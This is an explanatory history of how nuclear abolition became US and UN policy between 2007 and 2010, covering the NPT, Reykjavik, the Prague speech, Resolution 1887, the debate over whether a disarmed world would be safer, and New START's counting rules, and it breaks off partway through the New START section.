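# Nuclear Abolition as Official Policy: Its Rise After 2007, Its Stall After the Prague Speech, and What That Means for Restraint on AI

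## What nuclear abolition means and where it stood before 2007

Nuclear abolition is the elimination of all nuclear weapons in all states. Its supporters also call it "nuclear zero" or "a world without nuclear weapons". For most of the nuclear age it was a demand of protest movements and a common theme of speeches at the United Nations. Between 2007 and 2010 it became the declared policy of the United States, and the UN Security Council endorsed the goal unanimously. The United States and Russia then signed one treaty, New START, which limited both countries' long-range weapons. They agreed on no further cuts, the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the largest nuclear powers are now expanding or renewing their arsenals. The episode also bears on whether a group of states could agree to hold back the most capable AI systems and persuade their rivals to join.

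### Arms control, disarmament and abolition

Arms control sets agreed limits on weapons that rivals keep, to make their competition safer or cheaper. In the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) of 2002, the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 long-range warheads ready for use by 2012. Neither had to destroy any warheads, and both could store the ones they took off missiles. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) points out that negotiators had traditionally left out stored and shorter-range warheads and had not required anyone to take warheads apart.

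Disarmament means giving up some or all of one's weapons. South Africa, the clearest case, eliminated all its nuclear weapons in 1990 and then joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a non-nuclear country, according to USAFacts' *How many nuclear weapons does the US have*. Kazakhstan, Belarus and Ukraine had given up the Soviet weapons on their territory by 1996.

Abolition, the end point of disarmament, has been proposed but never achieved. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, which grew out of a scheme for an international agency to take over every technology needed to make a bomb. In the history *Struggling with The Bomb*, Ford (2025), a former US State Department official who is sceptical of the disarmament movement, sees every sign that the offer was sincere. The Soviet Union, already racing to build its own bomb, rejected the plan.

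A government can sign arms control treaties for decades without intending to eliminate its nuclear weapons, so the warhead totals below don't necessarily show whether that government sought abolition.

### Deterrence, and how to count an arsenal

Governments keep nuclear weapons mainly for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The aim is to make an aggressor doubt that force will get him what he wants and feel certain that using it will endanger what he values most. People who believe deterrence has kept the peace therefore see abolition as removing the safeguard against war.

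Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's promise to protect its allies with its own weapons. The best-known case is the US "nuclear umbrella" over NATO. Extended deterrence gives countries without nuclear weapons a stake in an ally's arsenal, and some of that arsenal is kept on their soil. *World nuclear forces, 2007* (Kile, Fedchenko and Kristensen, 2007) estimates that as many as 400 US nuclear bombs were in Europe in January 2007.

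Strategic weapons are long-range: intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles, and the bombs and cruise missiles carried by heavy bombers. Tactical weapons have shorter ranges and include nuclear artillery and bombs for fighter aircraft. During the Cold War, NATO relied on tactical weapons to offset the larger Soviet conventional forces and to link a war in Europe to the US strategic arsenal. Kile and colleagues estimated that in January 2007 Russia had about 2,330 operational tactical warheads and the United States had 500. No treaty has limited the number of tactical warheads.

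The size of a nuclear arsenal depends on which warheads are counted. Deployed warheads are ready on missiles or counted for bombers. The stockpile is the military's total, including warheads in storage. The official US definition of the stockpile excludes retired warheads, which are intact but awaiting dismantlement. Around the turn of 2007, the United States had about 5,000 deployed warheads, about 7,900 in the stockpile, and about 10,000 in total including retired warheads.

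These numbers can change independently. NNSA's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), a declassified series from the agency that maintains US warheads, shows that the stockpile fell by 2,144 warheads between September 2006 and September 2007. The United States dismantled 545 warheads in the same twelve months, so most of the reduction came from moving warheads to a different category.

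### The NPT bargain

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the five promise not to pass their weapons on, and all parties keep the right to civilian nuclear technology and sign up to Article VI. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

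Article VI of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), is a single sentence. Each party promises to negotiate "in good faith" on steps that would end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and lead to nuclear disarmament. The parties must also negotiate on a treaty on "general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control", which would cover conventional forces too.

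That wording gives a lawyer for a nuclear power plenty of room to argue. It is a promise to negotiate, and negotiations can fail. The only hint of a deadline applies to ending the arms race. The duty falls on all parties, including those without nuclear weapons. The same sentence also covers general disarmament, which no government expects soon.

Non-nuclear states still read Article VI as a promise, because their own obligations took effect immediately and had deadlines. Under Article III, the treaty's original members had to start negotiating inspection agreements within 180 days of its entry into force, and each agreement had to be in effect within eighteen months of the start of talks on it. If Article VI did not commit the five nuclear powers to disarm eventually, everyone else had given up a class of weapons forever while those five kept it. The preamble supports the non-nuclear states'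 reading, since it refers to eliminating nuclear weapons from national arsenals (though it ties this, too, to general disarmament). In its 1968 resolution commending the treaty, the United Nations General Assembly also asked the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament negotiations urgently.

In 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely. The non-nuclear states lost leverage, because the five nuclear-weapon states no longer had to fear that the treaty would lapse after its initial 25-year term. A year later, the reading of Article VI as a promise to disarm got its best legal support. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges of the International Court of Justice found unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" those negotiations, which goes beyond the text of Article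 VI. But the opinion was advisory, and the judges split seven to seven on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful. With the president's casting vote, the court held that it would generally be unlawful but that the court could not decide the case of a state whose survival was at stake.

Some former US officials shared the non-nuclear states' view that the treaty was a promise to disarm. *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, by three former cabinet secretaries and a former senator (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007), summarised the treaty as an agreement by the nuclear powers to give up their weapons over time.

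### Reykjavik, 1986

The US and Soviet leaders, who could have begun abolition, had once discussed it. In January 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. Many US officials treated this as propaganda, but President Ronald Reagan welcomed it, as declassified papers show (National Security Archive 2016). Reagan also hoped to make nuclear missiles obsolete through the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme begun in 1983 to develop defences that would shoot them down, partly from space. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was an obstacle to SDI because it restricted such defences in both countries.

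Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. By the last session, both leaders' written drafts would have halved strategic arsenals within five years. Over the next five years, Reagan's draft would have eliminated all ballistic missiles, where the Soviets were ahead, while Gorbachev's would have eliminated all strategic arms, including bombers. In the American record of that session, the U.S. Department of State's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986), the move from these proposals to abolition takes up only a few lines. Reagan said that eliminating all nuclear weapons would be fine with him. Gorbachev answered that they could do that, and George Shultz, the US secretary of state, said "Let's do it."

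Then they turned to missile defence. Gorbachev wanted both sides to confine testing to "laboratories" for ten years. Reagan would put off deploying defences for ten years but would not accept the word. He had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and he thought a future madman might build missiles again. Gorbachev replied that he could not go home having agreed to scrap his missiles while the United States developed a large-scale space defence. Reagan asked him to concede the point as a favour. Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle, and they left.

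Blanton and Savranskaya argue in *Reykjavik* that Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted to abolish nuclear weapons but feared different things. Reagan saw SDI as a safeguard, like a gas mask kept after the world has banned poison gas. Gorbachev feared it could be used to launch a first strike from space. Reagan repeatedly offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev told him that the Americans would not even share milking machines.

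Missile defence ended the talks, but it is less clear that it was the obstacle to abolition. Soviet scientists had already told Gorbachev that SDI probably would not work and would be cheap to counter. Within three weeks of the talks, he dropped his demand to confine SDI to the laboratory and asked only for a ban on testing in space. By then the Americans would not even discuss it. The news from the talks had appalled both US allies and the US military. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, compared it to an earthquake. Blanton and Savranskaya conclude that Reagan was the only person in Washington serious about giving up deterrence.

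Even Reagan was much more cautious in his follow-up order than he had been in the conversation. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 250*, the official US offer covers only ballistic missiles. The United States would keep its nuclear bombers, cruise missiles and artillery, and so could still protect NATO with nuclear weapons. Reagan also told his officials not to change their main military plans in the meantime. The exchange was spoken, with no agreed text, and most of one government then backed away from it, so it is weak evidence that abolition was ever achievable.

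Something smaller was. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 the two countries eliminated an entire class of land-based missiles.

### The cuts after the Cold War

The big reductions came in the 1990s. Washington and Moscow signed START I, a treaty to reduce strategic arms, in July 1991. In 1991 and 1992 their presidents also exchanged the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, reciprocal promises that dealt largely with tactical weapons and were not part of any treaty. The United States has since retired more than 90 percent of its tactical warheads. Its total stockpile halved from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 10,577 in 2000.

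The table compares peak warhead numbers with those around 2007. The official US figures come from NNSA. The figures that include retired warheads are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reproduced in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

| | 1986 | Around 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| US stockpile, without retired warheads (NNSA) | 23,317 | 7,853 (Sept 2006); 5,709 (Sept 2007) |
| US, with retired warheads (CNDP) | 24,401 | 10,104 (2006) |
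| Soviet Union/Russia, with retired warheads (CNDP) | 45,000 | 16,000 (2006) |
| Five NPT nuclear powers, with retired warheads (CNDP) | 70,481 | 26,854 (2006) |
| Deployed warheads, all countries (Kile and colleagues) | – | about 11,530 (Jan 2007) |

The Soviet and Russian numbers are uncertain because Moscow published almost nothing. Estimates of the Russian total for 2005 range from 17,000 in this series to 7,000 in the Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*. The Atomic Archive's US column matches the official count without retired warheads. If its Russian column also excludes them, more than half of Russia's warheads were waiting for dismantlement. On any of these counts, the world had far fewer nuclear weapons in 2005 than in 1986, and most of the fall came in the 1990s, as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) stress in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*.

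People disagree about why these cuts happened, and some doubt that they were ever steps toward zero. Ford holds that the cuts became possible because the Cold War was waning, and that they did not end it. The dates mostly fit his view, though the INF Treaty fits less well because the two sides signed it almost two years before the Berlin Wall fell.

### From the 2000 conference to 2006

The NPT's parties review the treaty every five years. As the 2000 conference opened, non-nuclear states complained about the slow pace of disarmament and were particularly angry at the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *2000 NPT Review Conference Final Document*. The US had failed to ratify the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) and was planning new missile defences.

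The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2000 review conference ended with the strongest language on abolition that the nuclear powers had ever accepted. Much of the pressure came from seven non-nuclear countries calling themselves the New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden). The treaty's five nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to "accomplish the total elimination of their nuclear arsenals", according to the text reprinted by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Mexico's ambassador said that what had always been implicit was now explicit. The undertaking was one of thirteen practical steps, which also included bringing the CTBT into force, making cuts irreversible, and negotiating within five years a ban on producing material for bombs. Rauf (2000), in *An Unequivocal Success?*, noted that this was the first time in the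 treaty's thirty years that the parties had adopted a fully negotiated final document by consensus.

The undertaking had no deadline, though, and the steps that accompanied it soon stalled or were abandoned. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The CTBT did not enter into force, talks on bomb material did not begin, and the 2005 review conference ended without agreement on substance.

In 2006 the nuclear powers were modernising their arsenals or planning to. President George W. Bush's administration proposed to produce new warheads for the first time since the Cold War, and the US Air Force was designing a new intercontinental missile to enter service from 2018. Russia was introducing a new missile, a new class of submarine and a new cruise missile. France and China also had new weapons on the way. At the start of the year Kile and Fedchenko listed Britain as the only NPT nuclear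 power without a significant modernisation programme, but before the year ended the British government announced that it would replace its missile submarines.

There was little diplomacy to offset this. START I was due to expire in 2009 with no successor in sight. In June 2006, President Vladimir Putin proposed a new treaty and complained of "stagnation" in disarmament (Federation of American Scientists, 2007). North Korea tested a nuclear device that October.

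China and India had long said they favoured abolition in principle, and all five NPT powers had a legal duty to negotiate towards it, but none had a plan or a budget for achieving it. Kile and colleagues, surveying the world's arsenals in January 2007, wrote that all five "appear determined to remain nuclear weapon powers for the foreseeable future".

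## 2007 to 2009: how abolition became official policy

In a *Wall Street Journal* article on 4 January 2007, four former senior officials asked the United States to lead a worldwide effort to eliminate nuclear weapons. George Shultz had attended the Reykjavik summit as Ronald Reagan's secretary of state. William Perry had been secretary of defense under Bill Clinton, and Henry Kissinger had been secretary of state under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. Sam Nunn, a Democrat, had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. In April 2009 President Barack Obama made their goal US policy.

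### The argument of the 2007 article

Shultz and colleagues say that deterrence was essential to security during the Cold War, but that relying on it was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective". They do not call nuclear weapons immoral.

One reason was the spread of nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow had built up their safeguards against accidents, misjudgements and unauthorised launches gradually, and had survived the mistakes they learned from. A new nuclear state would start without those safeguards, possibly with several nuclear-armed enemies. The number of relationships to keep stable rises from one with two nuclear powers to 36 with nine, though few of those are hostile. North Korea had just tested a nuclear device, and Iran was refusing to stop enriching uranium.

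The other reason was terrorism. The four authors thought terrorists were becoming more likely to get a nuclear weapon, and that no deterrent strategy would work on them. Deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, and a group without territory may have very little to lose.

Neither point shows that the United States should give up its own weapons. A government could accept both and respond only by guarding nuclear materials better and pressing North Korea and Iran harder. "A World Free of Nuclear Weapons" bases its case for abolition on the NPT. Non-nuclear countries had come to doubt that the nuclear powers would ever keep their side of the treaty, and the paper argues that the existing programmes against proliferation were not enough by themselves. It argues that the nuclear powers must both commit themselves to zero and take practical steps towards it. Without the commitment, other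 countries will not see the steps as fair or urgent, and without the steps, nobody will believe that zero is possible.

"A World Free of Nuclear Weapons" said that a joint effort towards zero would "lend additional weight" to the diplomacy with North Korea and Iran. This part of the argument is the least documented, and the article gave no example of a government that had stayed non-nuclear because the nuclear powers were disarming.

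Their programme starts with talks among the leaders of nuclear-armed countries, to turn abolition into a "joint enterprise". Eight steps follow:

- Change the Cold War posture of deployed weapons to give leaders more warning time, which makes an accidental or unauthorised launch less likely.
- Keep cutting nuclear forces substantially, in every country that has them.
- Eliminate the short-range weapons designed for forward deployment.
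- Work with both parties in the Senate to ratify the CTBT, and persuade other key states to ratify it.
- Secure all weapons, plutonium and highly enriched uranium to the highest possible standard.
- Get control of uranium enrichment, while guaranteeing countries reactor fuel at a reasonable price.
- Stop producing material for bombs worldwide, and phase highly enriched uranium out of civilian trade and research.
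- Do more to resolve the regional conflicts that lead countries to arm.

A government that meant to keep a few hundred nuclear weapons forever could sensibly take most of these steps. The list contains no dates or target numbers, and its steps end well before the last weapon is eliminated. The only passage on cheating is a statement that the world would need "effective measures" against threatening nuclear conduct.

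### What the authors added in 2008

The same four published a follow-up on 15 January 2008, which Shultz, Perry and colleagues reprint in *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons*. The follow-up was more specific than the first piece and focused more on Russia, since Russia and the United States held close to 95 percent of the world's warheads. The four wanted the two countries to extend START I's monitoring rules before the treaty expired on 5 December 2009, finish the SORT cuts as soon as possible, and then agree on further substantial cuts, which other nuclear powers would join as the numbers fell. They also wanted both countries to discard any remaining plans for massive attacks. They proposed that NATO and Russia start talks on consolidating their forward-deployed tactical weapons, as a first step towards counting and eventually eliminating them.

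The authors had a recent example of why security mattered. In August 2007, US Air Force personnel loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a plane and flew them across the country, and for 36 hours nobody knew the warheads were missing.

The important addition in the 2008 article was a proposal that the United States and Russia negotiate cooperative missile defences and early-warning systems, as Presidents Bush and Putin had proposed in 2002. The article warned that without such an agreement, broader nuclear cooperation would become "much more difficult". The 2007 article does not mention missile defence, which is odd given its emphasis on Reykjavik.

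They also answered the complaint that zero was out of reach. They compared the goal to the top of a very tall mountain that nobody could see yet, and acknowledged that it was tempting to say "we can't get there from here". They argued that countries should climb to where the top would come into view, because going further down or standing still was too dangerous. The comparison openly acknowledged that there was no known route to zero. It also allowed politicians to support moving toward zero even if they had doubts about the goal itself.

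### Why people listened, and how the idea spread

The four authors were harder to dismiss than the protest movements because they had run the policy they now wanted to replace. Two were Republicans and two were Democrats, so neither party could treat the proposal as the other's project. Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work had shaped deterrence theory, called their alliance "completely unexpected". In *A world without nuclear weapons*, Schelling (2009) wrote that nuclear-policy professionals were seriously discussing abolition for the first time since the 1960s.

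Their timing also helped. *Assessing Nuclear Competitions in the 21st Century* (2010), a study the Pentagon later released, traces the change to the breakdown of a broad agreement between Democrats and Republicans on what nuclear weapons were for. That agreement had lasted from Truman to the first President Bush but, according to the study, was gone by 2005.

By January 2008, fourteen other former secretaries of state, secretaries of defence and national security advisers had expressed what the four authors described as general support. They included Madeleine Albright, James Baker, Robert McNamara and Colin Powell. In June 2007 Margaret Beckett, then Britain's foreign secretary, had called for a vision of a world free of nuclear weapons and progressive steps to cut warheads. Japan and Australia announced an international commission on disarmament a year later.

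Former prime ministers, ministers and generals abroad wrote their own articles supporting abolition. Shultz and colleagues list fourteen, from thirteen countries. Only five appeared before Obama adopted the goal in April 2009, so most of this support cannot have caused the change in US policy. Most of the countries were American allies, and none of the articles came from China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

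The campaign group Global Zero tried to set the deadline that the four authors had left out. Matt Brown and Bruce Blair founded it, and 100 political, military, business and civic leaders launched it in Paris on 9 December 2008. Each signed a declaration calling for a binding, verifiable agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons by a fixed date. According to vanden Heuvel (2008), the group aimed to do this in 20 to 25 years, and its signatories from outside the Western alliance included a former chairman of Pakistan's joint chiefs of staff and a former Indian national security adviser. Under the group's outline, Russia and the United States would make deep cuts, the other nuclear powers would join them in phased reductions to zero, and international managers would oversee nuclear fuel.

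At its launch, Global Zero (2008) released a poll of 21 countries in which 76 percent of respondents favoured an agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons on a timetable. Support was 69 percent in Russia, 77 percent in the United States and 83 percent in China. But the question specified that all countries would be monitored for compliance, so the poll measured support for abolition assuming the problem of cheating had been solved, which was not the choice governments faced. According to The Simons Foundation Canada's *Global Zero*, the group later gathered more than 400,000 supporters and suspended operations indefinitely at the end of 2023.

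### The 2008 campaign

In August 2007 Obama, then a senator, promised to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years and to negotiate a verifiable ban on making more for weapons, according to Nukes of Hazard's *Sen. Barack Obama on Nuclear Weapons* (2007). In a Chicago speech two months later, which his campaign released as *On Fifth Anniversary of Speech Opposing Iraq War* (2007), he said that as president he would declare that "America seeks a world in which there are no nuclear weapons". He then ruled out unilateral disarmament and promised to keep a strong deterrent for as long as nuclear weapons existed. A press report reproduced in Physics Today's *Obama to urge elimination of nuclear weapons* described him as endorsing the January article.

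His Republican opponent, Senator John McCain, did not attack him over abolition. In March 2008, McCain said the United States should lead a global disarmament effort, according to Defense One's *John McCain, Nuclear Disarmament, and What Might Have Been* (2018). In Denver that May, he cited Reagan's dream of a world without nuclear weapons and said, "That is my dream, too." The New York Sun's *McCain Pledges To Work With Russia To Reduce Arsenals* reported that he called it "a distant and difficult goal".

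Observers disagreed about whether McCain had endorsed abolition, and his words support both readings. The Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, listed a world free of nuclear weapons first among the candidates' areas of agreement in *Obama vs. McCain* (2008). Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan official and a fierce opponent of disarmament, praised McCain in National Review (2008) for stopping short of the four authors' position. The goal had become respectable enough for both candidates to praise, and doing so carried little political risk because neither had to say what he would give up for it.

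### The Prague speech

On 1 April 2009, just before the Prague speech, Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, met in London and committed their two countries to "achieving a nuclear free world" as a long-term goal. A post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) described this as surprising, because Russian contacts had thought that Medvedev would avoid the phrase. The commitment appeared in *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Dmitry A. Medvedev* (Obama and Medvedev, 2009), which also noted that the two still disagreed about US missile defences in Europe and about who had caused the previous August's war in Georgia.

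Obama spoke in Prague four days later. In the central sentence of the speech, he declared "America's commitment to seek the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons" (Obama, 2009, *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*). Article VI is also a promise to pursue something, but Obama's was one president's statement about one country, and he did not tie it to general disarmament. He gave a moral reason as well as a strategic one, saying that the United States had a responsibility to act because it was the only country to have used a nuclear weapon.

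Obama, who was 47, then added a qualification: "This goal will not be reached quickly, perhaps not in my lifetime." In 1986 Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons within fourteen years, and Global Zero wanted it done in about 25. Obama's timescale was probably honest, but it set no deadline that his government could miss, so he could be judged only on his smaller promises.

He also pledged that as long as nuclear weapons existed, the United States would keep "a safe, secure, and effective arsenal" to deter any adversary and defend its allies, including the Czech Republic. If every nuclear power adopts that rule, none will disarm completely before the others, so they will all have to give up their last weapons at the same time. Supporters of new spending on the arsenal could also cite the pledge, and the four *Wall Street Journal* authors themselves called for such spending in January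 2010.

The pledge, along with a goal set beyond the president's lifetime, made the speech compatible with the Pentagon's existing position. Robert Gates, who stayed on as secretary of defence under Obama, had set out that position in September 2008 with Samuel Bodman, then the secretary of energy. They wrote that the country would need nuclear forces for the foreseeable future, partly because allies without American protection might build bombs of their own.

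The table sets out what Obama promised, when he said it would happen, and who else had to agree.

| Promise in Prague | Deadline | Whose agreement it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the role of nuclear weapons in US security strategy and urge others to do the same | None | The president's, for the US part |
| Keep a safe, secure and effective arsenal | As long as nuclear weapons exist | Congress, for the money |
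| Negotiate a legally binding and "sufficiently bold" successor to START I | End of 2009 | Russia, and two-thirds of the Senate to ratify |
| Seek further cuts that include all nuclear-weapon states | None | Russia, China, France, Britain |
| Pursue US ratification of the CTBT "immediately and aggressively" | None for the vote itself | Two-thirds of the Senate |
| Seek a verified treaty ending production of material for bombs | None | The states that could produce it |
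| Strengthen the NPT, with better-funded inspections and real consequences for violators | None | The treaty's parties |
| Build a new framework for civil nuclear cooperation, including an international fuel bank | None | Supplier and customer states |
| Seek engagement with Iran, accepting peaceful nuclear energy under rigorous inspection | None | Iran |
| Go forward with missile defence in Europe if it is cost-effective and proven | As long as the Iranian threat persists | The host countries |
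| Secure all vulnerable nuclear material worldwide | Within four years | The countries that hold it |
| Turn two existing initiatives against nuclear smuggling and terrorism into lasting institutions | None | Participating states |
| Host a global summit on nuclear security | Within a year | The governments invited |

Only three promises of new action had firm dates: the treaty with Russia, the securing of nuclear material, and the summit. START I's expiry in December had largely set the date for the treaty. The other two promises were about nuclear terrorism, and a president with no interest in abolition could have made them. The promise closest to abolition was cuts by all the nuclear powers, which Obama promised only to "seek", with no date.

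Missile defence was an awkward item on the list. The Czech government had agreed to host part of the planned American system, which Obama presented as a response to Iran. He told his audience that work would continue while Iran remained a threat, but that the system would become unnecessary if Iran changed course. Russia had not accepted that account of the system's purpose, a dispute the 2008 article had warned about.

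That morning, North Korea launched a rocket that it could adapt as a long-range missile. The launch supported Obama's argument and also showed how hard abolition would be. "Rules must be binding," he said. "Violations must be punished. Words must mean something."

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who supports disarmament, thought Obama's Prague speech hardly needed to change anything legally. In *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, Sagan (2009) points out that the US Constitution makes treaties the law of the land, so a president who commits the country to nuclear disarmament is promising to obey US law. Former officials had not always taken this duty seriously. John Deutch, a former director of the CIA, wrote in 2005 that the United States had been unwise to accept Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had no intention of pursuing disarmament. Obama's contribution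 was to say that the United States did intend to pursue it.

### Resolution 1887 and the Nobel Prize

Obama took the goal to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2009. He was the first US president to chair a Council summit, and the Council had held only four summits before, according to the White House. Fourteen heads of state or government attended. All fifteen members voted for Resolution 1887, including the five permanent members, which are also the five NPT nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had no seat on the Council.

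The resolution, printed in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009), opens with the members resolving "to create the conditions for a world without nuclear weapons" in a way that promotes stability and leaves no country less secure. This is a weaker commitment than Obama's, because a government can work on the conditions indefinitely and any government can say that they do not yet exist.

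Most of the resolution is about stopping proliferation. The Council called for disarmament negotiations, a test ban or an end to producing bomb material in only three of the 29 numbered paragraphs. Many of the others deal with inspections, exports, withdrawal from the NPT and terrorism. The Council encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back nuclear equipment from a customer that ended or broke its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also adopted Obama's four-year target for securing nuclear material. The resolution gave the nuclear powers much of what they wanted from other countries, and in return they restated obligations they already had.

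The vote for the goal was unanimous, but the leaders' speeches showed that the nuclear powers disagreed about who should move first. President Hu Jintao said China had always supported complete elimination, but that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first and those with smaller arsenals should follow. Medvedev said there was still too much distrust between nations to resolve their problems quickly, and that progress required strategic stability and security for every state. President Nicolas Sarkozy of France spent much of his speech on Iran and North Korea, and argued that the courage to impose sanctions would make efforts towards zero more credible. Gordon Brown, Britain's prime minister, offered to reduce his country's fleet of nuclear submarines while keeping the minimum deterrent it needed.

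Two weeks later Obama won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (2009) attaches "special importance" to his vision of and work for a world without nuclear weapons, and credits the vision with powerfully stimulating arms control negotiations. That credit was generous, since Obama had been in office for less than nine months and the one negotiation with a deadline, on the treaty with Russia, was unfinished. Scientific American's *Obama's Nuclear Arms Agenda Helps Him Win 2009 Nobel Peace Prize* (2009) called the choice controversial for that reason.

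### Would a disarmed world be safer?

Some critics rejected the whole idea. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option* quotes James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defence, attributing it to "American utopianism" and parochialism. Schelling's objection was more useful because he granted that abolition might happen and asked what the world would be like afterwards. He complained that hardly anyone in the new movement had asked why a world without nuclear weapons should be safer than one with some.

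He starts with what it means to "have" the bomb. Switzerland, he wrote, does not really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. A country that has dismantled its nuclear weapons is similar, because it still has people who know how to build them. The United States took about five years to make its first two bombs. India, having already built some, might need a few weeks. After abolition, the question would be how many weapons each government could produce, and how fast.

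Schelling thought inspectors could not remove this potential, because enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator. He argued that a responsible government would keep material available for an emergency, or would at least have to assume that others had done so.

If a major war looked likely, each former nuclear power would expect its rivals to start rebuilding their arsenals, so each would have a reason to start first. The winner of that race might bomb the enemy's half-finished weapons programme and demand surrender, threaten to bomb it unless the enemy let in inspectors, or strike at the enemy's leadership. Schelling noted that all of this would be in the interest of self-defence. The absence of nuclear weapons would not prevent the war itself. None existed when the Second World War began in 1939, and the United States invented, built and used them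 before it ended.

He concluded that abolition would leave perhaps a dozen countries with "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and targets already chosen, so that every crisis would be a nuclear crisis. He called this "a nervous world." The existing world, by contrast, had gone more than 63 years without nuclear use in war, through some eight wars in which one side had nuclear weapons.

Abolitionists had two kinds of reply. In *Freezer Burn, Part I* (2009), Alex Bollfrass, a researcher at the Stimson Center in Washington, disputed how much plutonium countries could hide. He wrote that only nine countries had uninspected material, and that most of them had produced so little that investigators could check their declarations with great certainty. He made an exception for the United States and Russia, whose Cold War production was so large that even thorough checks would leave several hundred bombs'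 worth of material in doubt. He proposed that they start exchanging and verifying records decades before the last cuts, while both still had thousands of warheads and little reason to lie.

In a second article, *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) doubted that anyone would race for a handful of bombs, arguing that destroying cities had never won a war. He added that the major powers would have disarmed only after improving their relations and agreeing to answer any violation with conventional force. This last point assumes much of what he needed to show, because Schelling was worried that relations would break down after the weapons were gone. Bollfrass also conceded that two countries could cheat, and a race between those two would matter most.

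Sagan met the objection more directly. He agreed that former nuclear powers could rearm, but argued that this would also restrain them, because a government that rushed to rebuild would know that its rivals could do the same. A weaker, latent form of deterrence would survive, provided that monitoring improved enough that no country could start rebuilding without the others noticing. He also expected tougher enforcement, because leaders who had given up their arsenals would worry more about a cheat than leaders with large arsenals, who can tell themselves that a new nuclear state will be deterred like the others.

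The British strategist Michael Quinlan had already doubted this kind of deterrence because it depends on wisdom and foresight worldwide. Sagan answered that a world of many nuclear arsenals depends on wisdom even more, and that failures of wisdom would do less damage in a world without nuclear weapons.

Schelling and Sagan disagreed largely because they compared abolition with different alternatives. Schelling compared it with the world of 2009, in which the established nuclear powers had quiet relations and he saw no arms race coming. Sagan compared it with a future in which many more countries had the bomb, because he thought that non-nuclear states might not stay in the NPT if the nuclear powers kept their weapons. If he was right, abolition might be the better choice even if it left the world nervous. Schelling thought that disarmament by the five NPT powers had little bearing on North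 Korea, Iran or terrorists. The 2007 article had assumed the opposite without documenting it, and nobody in 2009 had good evidence to settle the question.

The dispute mattered less for the first steps Obama planned. Schelling believed that drastic reductions made sense, and he thought the prospects for substantial American and Russian cuts were good. He did worry that storing warheads away from their missiles, as some had proposed, could give an attacker more points at which to disable them.

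## 2010: New START and the price of ratifying it

Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, a year after Obama's speech there and four months after START I expired. The treaty was the only promise Obama kept among those in the speech that needed the Senate's approval. To win ratification, he offered senators a ten-year plan for new submarines, bombers and warhead plants, and people still disagree about whether he conceded too much.

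### The three limits

Each country had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to get under three ceilings:

- 1,550 deployed warheads.
- 700 deployed delivery vehicles, meaning long-range missiles in silos, mobile launchers or submarines, plus heavy bombers equipped for nuclear weapons.
- 800 launchers in all, which adds empty silos and submarine tubes, test launchers, and bombers under repair.

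The third ceiling mattered because a country with hundreds of empty silos could refill them quickly. Each country could choose its own mix of forces within the ceilings, whereas START I had set separate caps on the warheads on mobile missiles and on the heaviest missiles. New START would last ten years, and the two governments could extend it for up to five more.

### Why a bomber counted as one warhead

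Under START I, the two sides agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile, usually the most it had ever carried in a test, and multiplied that figure by the number of deployed missiles. New START instead counted the warheads actually on each missile, so a missile built for three warheads but carrying one counted as one.

This method didn't work for bombers, because neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on them from day to day and an inspector would always have counted zero. The negotiators needed some number, so they agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), a guide written for members of Congress. The Obama administration also had a strategic argument for counting bombers leniently. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and their crews can be called back, which makes them less useful than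 missiles for a surprise attack.

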